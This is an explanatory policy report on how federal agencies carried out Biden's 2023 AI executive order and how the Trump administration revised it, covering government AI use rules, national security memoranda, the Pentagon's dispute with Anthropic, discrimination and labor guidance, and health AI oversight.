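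Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt a set of minimum practices for covered uses of AI, or stop those uses until they did. This was one of the few prohibitions that resulted from work under the order, and it applied only to the government.

Section 10.1(f) also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright. It advised them to limit access to particular services based on their risks, and to let staff try secure tools for routine work.

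### One use: finding benefit fraud

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits wants software to flag claims that look fraudulent. OMB's list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting included detecting fraud in government services. The agency's chief AI officer could decide that the presumption didn't fit, but only after a written risk assessment of this particular system. The officer could reasonably decide that if investigators treated a flag as a minor tip, but not if a flag automatically stopped someone's payments.

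If the software is covered, the agency has to take these steps before using it:

1. It writes an impact assessment that states the expected benefit, such as money saved, along with the risks and the quality of the data. If the benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the risks, it should not use the software.
2. It tests the software in realistic conditions. If the supplier won't share the code, the agency can feed in sample claims and study the results.
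3. Officials who had no direct part in developing the software review the assessment and the test results.
4. It checks for discrimination, including through data that stands in for a protected trait.
5. It consults the people affected. OMB did not expect agencies to consult the suspects in a fraud investigation, but suggested that they consider asking civil society groups or academics.

The fourth step could easily require changes to the software. Suppose the software isn't given claimants' national origin but treats regular money transfers abroad as suspicious. Tests show that it flags 6% of honest claims from immigrants and 2% of other honest claims. The agency would have to reduce the gap, perhaps by removing the transfers from the data. If it couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the software for decisions.

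Once the software is running, the agency has to monitor it, train staff not to trust it blindly, and repeat the real-world tests at least once a year. If a flag leads the agency to reject a claim, it has to tell the claimant, though it can wait if the notice would interfere with an active investigation. Where practicable, it also has to let the claimant appeal to a human.

The claimant could not opt out of the software, because OMB's opt-out requirement exempted AI that agencies use solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. The exemption is sensible, since anyone planning fraud would otherwise opt out, but it makes the appeal much more important. None of these rules bound the states, which run many benefit programs with federal money.

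### Extensions and waivers

An agency that couldn't meet the December deadline could ask OMB for up to one more year. Its chief AI officer could also waive a requirement for a particular system if following the requirement would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency had to publish a summary, as far as the law allowed.

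These conditions made it hard to hide a waiver from OMB, but OMB learned of one only after an agency officer had granted it. That officer was also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which was a clear conflict of interest.

### The purchasing memorandum

M-24-10's provisions on buying AI were mostly recommendations, such as testing suppliers' claims and getting documents on a model's limitations. Section 10.1(d) gave OMB another 180 days to find a way to bring contracts into line with the guidance. OMB met this requirement with M-24-18, issued on the day of the deadline, 24 September 2024.

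M-24-18 required agencies to write contracts that let them move their data and models to another supplier, to avoid depending on one company. Suppliers could not use the government's non-public data to train commercial AI without explicit consent, and had to report serious incidents. The memorandum applied to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 23 March 2025. Trump's OMB replaced it eleven days after that date, so it had almost no time to affect purchases.

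### How much AI, and how many new staff?

In December 2024, OMB published a combined list of more than 1,700 AI uses across the government, over twice as many as the year before. Agencies identified 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. Later additions raised these totals to 2,133 and 351. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list their uses individually, so the true number was higher. Some of the growth may reflect better record-keeping.

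OMB had reportedly granted extensions for 206 uses by then, so the duty to stop using non-compliant AI had not yet taken effect for many of the systems it covered. Trump took office before the extensions ran out.

Section 10.2 dealt with the shortage of people who could do this work. It set up a task force to speed up hiring and required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to consider letting agencies hire AI specialists directly, without the usual ranking of candidates. Agencies could also share a pool of applicants, so a good candidate one agency turned down did not have to start again at another.

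The White House counted more than 150 new AI staff by April 2024, more than 200 by July and more than 250 by October. The hiring was quick by federal standards, but the total was small for a government with over two million civilian employees. It was just enough to assign one person to each rights- or safety-impacting use on OMB's first list.

Many of the new staff were still on probation when the Trump administration began dismissing probationary employees in February 2025, and AI specialists were among those who lost their jobs. In December 2025, the administration announced its own hiring drive, the U.S. Tech Force, to bring in about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms.

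### What Trump's OMB kept

OMB replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, on using AI, merged the rights and safety categories into one called "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to apply the new minimum practices.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers and yearly lists of uses | Required | Kept |
| Deadline for minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
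| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Appeals for people harmed by a decision | Required where practicable | Kept |
| Checks for discrimination | A separate practice | Only civil rights effects, as part of the impact assessment |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required | Dropped |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Dropped |
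| Waivers by the chief AI officer | Allowed | Kept |

The new memorandum is closer to the old one than one would expect from Trump's criticism of Biden's AI policy. But dropping the notice weakens the appeal process, because a disability claimant who doesn't know that software flagged the claim is less likely to challenge the flag.

M-25-22, on buying AI, kept the protections against dependence on one supplier and against unapproved training on government data. It added a preference for American AI.

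Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" then also required language models to be truthful and politically neutral. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, put a softer version into a standard contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, and that most of the earlier language about "unbiased AI" is gone.

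The same clause requires suppliers to report within seven days any material change that makes a model significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate, and lets the government suspend the model at any time. This is stricter than M-24-10, which only recommended that agencies keep monitoring products after buying them.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Section 4.8 of the order called for a memorandum to guide military and intelligence agencies in adopting AI. The memorandum was also meant to protect the rights and safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of other people. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). It is nearly 40 pages long, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes it as by far the fullest statement of American policy on the subject up to then.

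The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three aims: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to build international rules for AI.

Much of the text on the first aim is industrial policy. The drafters thought the United States could lose its lead if it ran short of chips, electricity or skilled people.

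- **Chips.** The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the likeliest ways for foreign actors to disrupt them. Officials who review foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would expose valuable AI techniques.
- **Energy.** The White House chief of staff's office had to coordinate faster permits for AI data centers and for the clean power plants, transmission lines and fiber-optic cables that serve them.
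- **Talent.** The memorandum made it a national security priority to bring in skilled foreigners, in addition to the order's own instructions on visas. Defense and intelligence agencies also had to revise their hiring policies and speed up security clearances where they could.

Biden signed the memorandum less than two weeks before the election. Its 90-day tasks were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration, and its 180-day tasks were due that April. Almost all of the work therefore depended on an administration that had promised to revoke the order that called for the memorandum.

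### Voluntary tests of the newest models

NSM-25 made the U.S. AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted officials to test their models. The institute had 180 days to seek pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyber attacks or chemical and biological weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other models that could do these things.

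Other agencies handled the classified testing. The National Security Agency had 120 days to build a test for hacking abilities, and the Energy Department had the same time to work on one for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, and to test versions its staff had modified to perform better. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days.

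Unlike the order's reporting rules, this would have let officials run their own tests, though a company could refuse. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it would tell the developer and recommend safeguards, but NSM-25 gave it no power to delay the release.

Some companies did cooperate, and by the end of 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had published results from tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The institute kept the job of arranging voluntary tests after it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

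### Forbidden uses and high-impact uses

The White House published a companion framework on the same day as NSM-25. It banned some uses of AI in national security systems and allowed others, called high-impact uses, only with safeguards such as risk assessments, testing and human oversight. Examples include:

| Subject | Prohibited | High-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights | Classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat |
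| Biometrics | Inferring a person's religion, race or politics from biometric data alone | Identifying people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action |
| Immigration | Making the final decision on a person's status | Helping to determine that status |
| Intelligence | Circulating a report based only on AI output without warning its readers | Using AI as the only means of producing a finished analysis |
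| Weapons | Removing humans from steps critical to the President's decisions on nuclear weapons | Handling chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could become weapons |

The framework's ban on using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech changed little, because such suppression was already illegal. It added more by banning the use of AI to infer people's emotions, with narrow exceptions, and to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people.

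### Did it limit officials too little or too much?

Civil liberties groups thought the limits were too weak. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the policy left national security agencies to police themselves. An agency's own chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for high-impact uses, and much of the oversight would be secret. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, so outsiders could not check whether it loosened any of the public limits.

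The memorandum describes the annex as covering "additional sensitive national security issues", such as countering adversaries' use of AI. This is a fair reason for some secrecy, and the framework was public. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about waivers, because people outside the government could not count them or judge the reasons for them.

In a 2026 memorandum, Trump criticized earlier administrations for having "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's use of AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had argued when he presented NSM-25 that clear rules would help officials move faster, because those who are unsure what the law allows tend to avoid new technology.

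Biden's rules did not stop the military from adopting advanced AI, since Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model on classified networks while the rules were taking shape. But there is too little evidence to say how fast adoption would have gone without them.

### The replacement of June 2026

NSM-25 outlasted the order by more than 16 months. *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (Covington, 2024) had left open whether Trump would rescind, replace or keep it. He did not revoke it on his first day, though he could have (Shaw, *The National Security Memo on AI*, 2025).

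He replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the companion framework.

NSPM-11 has no list of prohibited uses. It requires AI in national security to comply with the Constitution and privacy law, and forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It leaves the details to a governance policy, which should follow M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". Officials had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write that policy, and the Pentagon had the same deadline to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The governance policy does not appear to be public. NSPM-11 also provides for its own classified annex, so the old objection to secrecy still applies.

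Observers disagree about the direction of NSPM-11. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses it of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) counts it as one of two directives in which Trump moved away from giving AI companies a fairly free hand. Both are partly right, since the memorandum loosens the written limits on officials and tightens control over suppliers. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

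### What the Pentagon requires of its suppliers

The new demands on suppliers grew out of a dispute with Anthropic (Freedberg, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February, the company refused to drop these terms, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion.

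Hegseth announced within days that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. The government usually reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and by September it was preparing to finish moving its classified work to other suppliers in October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

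Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in the summer. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

Seventeen former officials from both parties asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they argued the label was a pretext for punishing the company for its public positions, and that the ruling threatens every defense contractor. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that day that it would.

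NSPM-11 turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them to the White House.

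The argument for this policy is that a company shouldn't be able to switch off a system in the middle of a military operation or overrule elected officials on how to fight. But a supplier can no longer act alone if it discovers that its model is behaving dangerously or that someone is misusing it. Even an urgent repair needs approval if it materially changes the model. Protection against misuse then depends almost entirely on the government's own rules, some of which are still missing or secret.

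Suppliers of language models must also show that their products meet Trump's standards of truthfulness and neutrality. Pentagon guidance of 20 October 2026 provides sample contract terms and instructs buyers to get enough information from suppliers to judge whether the products meet them, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Buyers can adapt the terms to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory.

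Some senators want the Pentagon to learn more about the models it already uses. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes their October 2026 bill, which would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Biden's order had required reports from developers of the largest models, whether or not they sold to the government.

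## What did the order do about discrimination and about workers?

Section 7 of the order directed agencies to apply existing discrimination law to AI, but the order created no new civil right. Section 6 covered workers and called for two reports on jobs, a set of principles for employers, and guidance on pay. Agencies delivered most of this in 2024, nearly all of it as advice. In 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the part of discrimination law that matters most for AI.

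### One hiring tool, two legal tests

The Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, produced under the order, says algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system contributes to "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavor people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. "Treatment" and "impacts" match the two main ways to prove discrimination in American law. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact is harm to one group, intended or not, from a practice that looks neutral but lacks a good enough justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law on job discrimination.

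Suppose a company uses software to screen 600 men and 400 women for office jobs. It passes 240 of the men (40%) and 100 of the women (25%), so the women's rate is 62.5% of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The gap is also nearly five standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The software isn't given an applicant's sex. It learned from past hiring decisions to mark down anyone with more than six months out of work, and more of the women had taken time off to raise children. A rejected woman could sue and show that this penalty caused the gap. Halvorsen would then have to prove that the penalty is related to the job and a business necessity. Even then, she could win by showing that Halvorsen refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the company as well with less harm to women.

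If a manager had added the penalty to keep women out, that would be disparate treatment, and the applicant could also seek compensatory and punitive damages. But a model has no motives for a court to examine, and its buyer may not know what patterns it learned, so an applicant who had to prove intent would usually lose.

### Courts, police and forensic laboratories

Section 7.1 gave the Attorney General 90 days to have the heads of federal civil rights offices meet about AI. They had met four times by around the order's first anniversary, according to the Department of Justice's *Readout of the Justice Department’s Interagency Convening on Advancing Equity in AI*.

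The order also gave the Attorney General a year to report on AI in criminal justice. The Department of Justice submitted a short version on the due date, 29 October 2024, and the full report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), on 3 December. Much of the report concerns risk assessments, which estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offense. Judges consult them on bail and sentencing, and every state appears to use some form.

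The department found that these tools can outperform human judgment alone but are still often wrong. In California's comparison of several pretrial tools, only about a sixth to a quarter of the people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offense.

A tool can also be fair by one measure and unfair by another. In a made-up example, police later re-arrest 400 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. The tool labels 400 people in the first group high-risk, and police re-arrest 200 of them. It labels 200 people in the second group high-risk, and police re-arrest 100 of them. The high-risk label is right half the time for both groups. But among people who are not re-arrested, the tool mislabels 200 of 600 in the first group (33%) and 100 of 800 in the second (12.5%).

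When re-arrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool generally can't equalize every type of error rate across them. Re-arrest rates may also reflect where police patrol. The department advised agencies to write down their criteria for accuracy and bias before adopting a tool, which at least makes their choice of criteria open.

If predictive policing software sends more officers to a neighborhood, they record more crime there, and a model trained on those records sends even more officers. The department suggested filtering out data that came from police responses to earlier predictions. It also told police to consider alternatives that don't use AI.

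On forensics, the report describes how software that interprets mixed DNA samples gained wider acceptance. Early studies of its accuracy mostly involved the companies selling it, and presidential science advisers called for more evidence. Laboratories then ran their own studies, and vendors gave opposing lawyers better access to the code, but a 2021 NIST draft still found gaps.

The report's firmest recommendation is that agencies not use a risk assessment whose workings are a trade secret. It also recommends that defendants be told when a tool was used and, where feasible, be able to correct errors in their data. But this is only advice, and state and local bodies handle most criminal cases. The full report came out seven weeks before Biden left office. In April 2025, after the order was revoked, the Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarized the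 full report for justice officials.

### Public benefits

State and local agencies run many federal benefit programs, so section 7.2 directed the Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture to advise those agencies on automated systems. Both departments published their documents on 29 April 2024.

The Agriculture Department's framework, USDA (2024), covers 16 nutrition programs that reach one in four Americans each year. Suppose a state's AI system recommends denying a mother food benefits. Under the framework:

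- the application tells her that the state uses AI;
- a caseworker who can calculate benefits without the tool checks her case and takes responsibility for the denial;
- she gets the main reasons in plain language;
- a person, not another automated system, hears her appeal first;
- the state looks for patterns in the decisions that appeals overturn.

The state should also test the system for bias before using it and at least once a year afterwards, and be able to switch it off quickly. Staff who review its recommendations need enough time to do it properly. If they routinely approve whatever the system recommends, the state should stop using the system until the process is fixed.

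The framework's largest gap is that it doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. Such software can do just as much harm. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. USDA "strongly encouraged" states to apply the same principles to these systems but did not require it.

The Health Department's plan explains how OMB's categories of risky government AI apply to benefits (HHS, 2024). The law firm Reed Smith highlights the plan's advice that agencies assess the risks before they deploy AI. The plan also lists topics for guidance the department was considering, but the department had less than nine months left to write any.

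Neither document bound the states. USDA expected each nutrition program to follow up with its own rules or guidance, and it continued to advise states after the revocation. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a USDA memo on food benefits revised that February, encouraged states to use AI and other automation within the limits of the law. The food benefits statute itself gives households a right to a hearing and generally reserves eligibility decisions for public employees hired on merit.

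### Contractors, landlords and lenders

The Labor Department had a year to advise federal contractors on AI in hiring and did so in April 2024, six months early. Its main message was that contractors can't pass their legal responsibility to the software's vendor. If Halvorsen had federal contracts, it would have to keep records of how the tool screened people. Once it found the gap between men and women, it would also have to show that the tool's criteria predicted job performance. The department also recommended telling applicants about the software and having people oversee it.

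The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued two documents in May 2024. In its guidance on tenant screening, it asked landlords and screening companies to rely only on accurate, relevant records, to publish their criteria, and to let applicants dispute mistakes. An eviction case that the tenant won, for example, is weak evidence of whether she will pay her rent. In the other document, on online advertising, HUD warned that a platform could break the law if its software showed housing ads mainly to people of one race, even if the advertiser hadn't asked for that.

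On lending, the order could only encourage two independent regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to act. In mid-2024, they and four other regulators finished a binding rule on software that estimates the value of homes. It requires lenders to have quality controls for the software, including controls to ensure that they comply with discrimination law. Congress had ordered this rule in 2010, and the regulators had proposed it before Biden signed the order, so the order had little to do with it.

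### Which jobs are exposed?

Section 6 gave the President's Council of Economic Advisers 180 days to report on AI and jobs. The council published its first results in March 2024 and a longer analysis that July.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a Labor Department database that scores how important 41 work activities are to each occupation. Following earlier research, the economists picked 16 activities that AI seemed most able to do. They put all the scores on a common scale, then subtracted the average importance of the other 25 activities from the average for those 16. They called the top quarter of occupations on this measure highly exposed. These occupations employ 20% of workers.

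Exposure alone doesn't mean that a job is at risk, because AI can also make a worker more productive. The council looked at how difficult the exposed activities were in each job and assumed that AI would be more likely to replace people where the work was simpler. Fox Business' *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI* reported that about half of the exposed workers, or 10% of the workforce, were in this vulnerable group.

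About 90% of workers in architecture and engineering were highly exposed to AI, but the council classed only 4% as vulnerable. Vulnerable workers were most concentrated in office support and transportation. Exposure was highest among lower-middle earners, affecting more than a third of them. If AI replaces bookkeeping clerks and helps electrical engineers, it could widen the gap between their incomes.

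The 20% figure depends on the cutoff the economists chose, and they acknowledged that occupations just above and just below it hardly differ. It isn't a forecast of job losses, since their method can't predict total employment or timing. They found that employment in vulnerable occupations was already growing more slowly than in other exposed ones, but they couldn't tell whether AI or earlier computers had caused this.

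### Displaced workers, employers and pay

The Labor Secretary had the same 180 days to report on how well federal programs could help people who lose their jobs to AI. The order did not require the report to be published, and it apparently never was.

The Federal Register text required the report to cover unemployment insurance, job training and "formerly operational" programs, and to suggest new laws if necessary. An obvious candidate for the last group of programs was Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and extra income support for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, and which stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. A version for AI would run into the council's problem of proving that AI caused a job loss. Helping everyone who loses a job would be simpler but more expensive.

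The Labor Department published eight principles for employers in May 2024 and followed them with detailed best practices in October. They include telling workers and job seekers about AI systems, limiting the data employers collect, retraining people whose jobs change, and bargaining in good faith with unions over AI and electronic monitoring. The department also advised employers not to rely solely on AI for major decisions such as hiring and firing, and advised developers to commission independent audits and publish the results.

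None of this was binding. According to the Department of Labor, an employer could commit to the principles "without implementing any of these best practices". The order itself only told other agencies to consider encouraging employers to adopt them.

The guidance on pay was more concrete because the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 already settles the question. Suppose a claims processor earns $20 an hour and works 43 hours in a week, but monitoring software records only 40 because it counts three hours of reading paper files as idle time. Her employer owes her three hours of overtime at $30, or $90. The department's April 2024 bulletin explained that employers remain responsible for such errors and that short breaks generally count as paid time.

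### Too weak, or too ideological?

Civil rights and labor groups generally welcomed the order's aims but wanted rules that people could enforce. Unions had backed a Senate bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, that would prohibit employers from relying only on software for decisions such as hiring and firing. The Labor Department gave similar advice, but workers couldn't sue employers for ignoring it.

The administration said agencies could enforce existing laws. Kristen Clarke, who led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, promised "a whole-of-government approach to enforcing civil rights and related laws", according to Biometric Update (2024). A president can't create a right to sue by executive order, but Biden could have set binding conditions on federal contracts, as earlier presidents had. He didn't do so for AI in hiring. Relying on enforcement also works only as long as officials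 want to enforce the laws.

Opponents objected to the ideas behind these provisions, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Companies also faced overlapping advice from several agencies. The National Law Review's *An Oxymoron or a Road Map?* notes that the Labor Department's principles closely followed earlier guidance from its contracting office and from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator for job discrimination.

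Defenders could reply that most of section 7 concerns "unlawful discrimination", which companies already had to avoid. This is a good answer for hiring and housing but a weaker one for public benefits. For benefit systems, the order also set a goal of "equitable and just outcomes", which is broader than obeying the law. USDA went further, advising that a state can't use an AI system if testing finds "disparate outcomes". Halvorsen could defend its software by proving a business necessity, but USDA's framework offers no such defense. A system that correctly applied an eligibility rule could fail the test only because more people in one group had incomes above the limit.

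### The retreat from disparate impact

Revoking the order had little direct effect on these documents, most of which were advice that agencies could withdraw anyway. Two later actions by Trump mattered more. On 21 January 2025 he revoked Executive Order 11246, which had banned discrimination by federal contractors since 1965 and was the basis for much of the Labor Department's guidance to them. On 23 April, in Executive Order 14281, he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to begin repealing rules that relied on it.

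He argued that companies afraid of being sued over unequal results will start choosing people by race or sex to even out the numbers. The risk is real, but deliberately choosing people that way is generally illegal too, and there are other remedies. For example, Halvorsen could drop the penalty for career gaps and treat every applicant alike.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the law that remains depends on what Congress wrote and how courts read it.

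| Area | What changed | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The EEOC planned to close charges based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025 | Title VII, including disparate impact; applicants can still sue |
| Federal contractors | Trump revoked the 1965 order | Title VII, and separate laws on disabled workers and veterans |
| Housing | HUD appears to have withdrawn its 2024 guidance | The Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court read in 2015 to cover disparate impact |
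| Credit | The CFPB proposed in November 2025 to stop recognizing disparate impact | The ban on intentional discrimination, and the duty to give reasons for refusing credit |
| Federally funded programs | The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules in December 2025 | The ban on intentional discrimination |
| Pay | The Department of Labor warns that its older news releases may not reflect current policy | The Fair Labor Standards Act |

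Enforcement now depends more on private lawsuits. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40 who had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system, pursue a nationwide claim that the company's screening software had a disparate impact on older people. Few rejected applicants can bring such a case, because they rarely know that software screened them out or how it scored other applicants. Some states now regulate employers' use of AI. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and has prohibited uses that have a discriminatory effect.

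## How did the order protect consumers, patients and personal data?

The order left consumer protection to the agencies that already regulated each sector. It required the Departments of Health and Human Services (HHS), Transportation and Education to act, but only encouraged independent regulators to do so. Its privacy provisions mainly covered the government's own handling of personal data. Agencies mostly produced advice. The main binding rules on AI in health care were issued under older statutes, and HHS had proposed them before Biden signed the order.

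### Three departments with orders, and regulators without

Section 8 of the order requires the three secretaries to act, but it only encourages independent regulators to consider writing new rules or explaining how their existing ones apply to AI. For example, a financial regulator could clarify that a bank must check the AI services it buys from other companies and be able to explain how it uses them.

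Agencies could start at once because they already had staff who knew the field and powers granted by Congress. But relying on existing powers makes a person's protection depend on who provides the service. A hospital that uses AI to assess a patient's symptoms has to follow federal rules on medical privacy and discrimination, and often on medical devices. If the patient types the same symptoms into a general chatbot at home, most of those rules don't apply.

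### What the Health Department had to produce

| Task | Due | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an AI task force | 28 January 2024 | Set up that month |
| Strategy for judging the quality of health AI | Late April 2024 | Announced in April 2024; the later strategic plan also covers the subject |
| Consider action on discrimination law | Late April 2024 | A rule already in progress, finished that spring |
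| Program to record clinical errors caused by AI | 29 October 2024 | Started, but still taking shape after the deadline |
| Strategy for regulating AI in drug development | 29 October 2024 | Apparently no separate public document |
| Strategic plan for health and human services | A year after the task force began | Released 10 January 2025 |

HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025) is nearly 200 pages long and covers topics from laboratory research to child welfare. According to its disclaimer, it creates no rights or obligations for the public. The American Hospital Association (2025) likewise noted that the plan had no immediate regulatory impact.

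Many of the planned actions only commit officials to "explore" or "consider" something. For instance, they would explore whether to require hospitals to set up committees that review all their uses of AI. Trump revoked the order ten days after the plan came out, so officials had almost no time to carry it out.

### Checking a tool before and after it reaches patients

The order called for ways to assess health AI before it goes on sale and to check it afterwards against real-world data. The later check matters because a model that works well in its developer's tests can fail elsewhere. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on their own hospital's patients and found that it missed two-thirds of the cases.

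The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, reviews AI that counts as a medical device. Some software that advises doctors doesn't count if it shows the basis for its advice, so that doctors don't have to rely mainly on the recommendation. Manufacturers can submit a plan for updating an AI device after approval. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those updates without a new application each time.

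A rule called HTI-1 covers some software that the FDA doesn't review. It applies to electronic health record systems certified by HHS, which 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians' offices had adopted by 2021. From 1 January 2025, developers of these systems had to give users a standard set of information, often called a "model card", about the decision-support AI they supplied, whatever its level of risk. But HTI-1 involves no approval process, so a hospital could read that a sepsis model had been tested only on adults and still use it on children.

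From 1 May 2025, another rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, required health programs with HHS funding to take steps to find and reduce discrimination by their decision tools. HHS had proposed this rule in 2022 and HTI-1 in April 2023, both before the order, so the order deserves little credit for either.

HHS expected to need industry's help with broader testing, because there would be too many tools and local conditions for the government to check alone. This is realistic, but one group it cited, the Coalition for Health AI, includes technology developers. Such a group can usefully write common tests, but someone independent should judge the results. HHS planned to explore incentives for outside audits, though it had not required any.

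### Recording the errors

The order's most original health task was an error-reporting program, which would define how hospitals should identify clinical errors caused by AI, specify a central place to record those that caused harm, and share the lessons. The program would rely on Patient Safety Organizations, which collect confidential reports from hospitals and other providers under a 2005 law. HHS's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) oversees these organizations.

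AHRQ's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024), a notice published two days after the deadline, announced a public meeting on 15 November to discuss how to carry out the order. By January 2025, AHRQ had searched existing reports for problems that might involve AI. But HHS's long-term priorities still included using the national patient safety database as the "central tracking repository".

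That database was a weak foundation. Before an AI error can reach it, someone has to notice the error and connect it to the AI, the hospital has to report it to a safety organization, and the organization has to pass it on. Reports can disappear at every step:

- In simulations, 75% of physicians missed an error in a message that AI had drafted for them to send to a patient, as Raj Ratwani of the hospital group MedStar Health told an event covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).
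- Hospitals' own systems failed to capture 49% of the patient harm that federal inspectors found, whatever its cause.
- Only 3 of the 44 safety organizations known to work with hospitals sent data to the national database in 2022.

According to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a report by the HHS inspector general, the database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one safety organization said it collected 500,000 a year by itself. AHRQ can't require anyone to send data to the database.

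The 2005 law generally keeps these reports out of lawsuits, so that hospitals will admit mistakes. Some patient advocates told the inspector general that hospitals might abuse this protection to hide harm from families. It is reasonable to keep reports secret in order to learn about errors, but the secrecy is harder to justify when so few reports reach the national database.

In March 2026, Nicoleta Economou, who leads AI governance at Duke Health, said there was "still no standard way" to detect consistently when AI had contributed to a safety event. Duke was adding a flag for AI to its reporting system. Medicare has a 2026 improvement activity for clinicians who add such a field, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, though nothing ties it to Biden's order. AHRQ's *NPSD Data Spotlights* includes an analysis of reports submitted up to June 2025, so the national database continued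 after the order ended. It is less clear whether the AI program also continued. HHS announced in March 2025 that it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy.

### Drugs, and health policy under Trump

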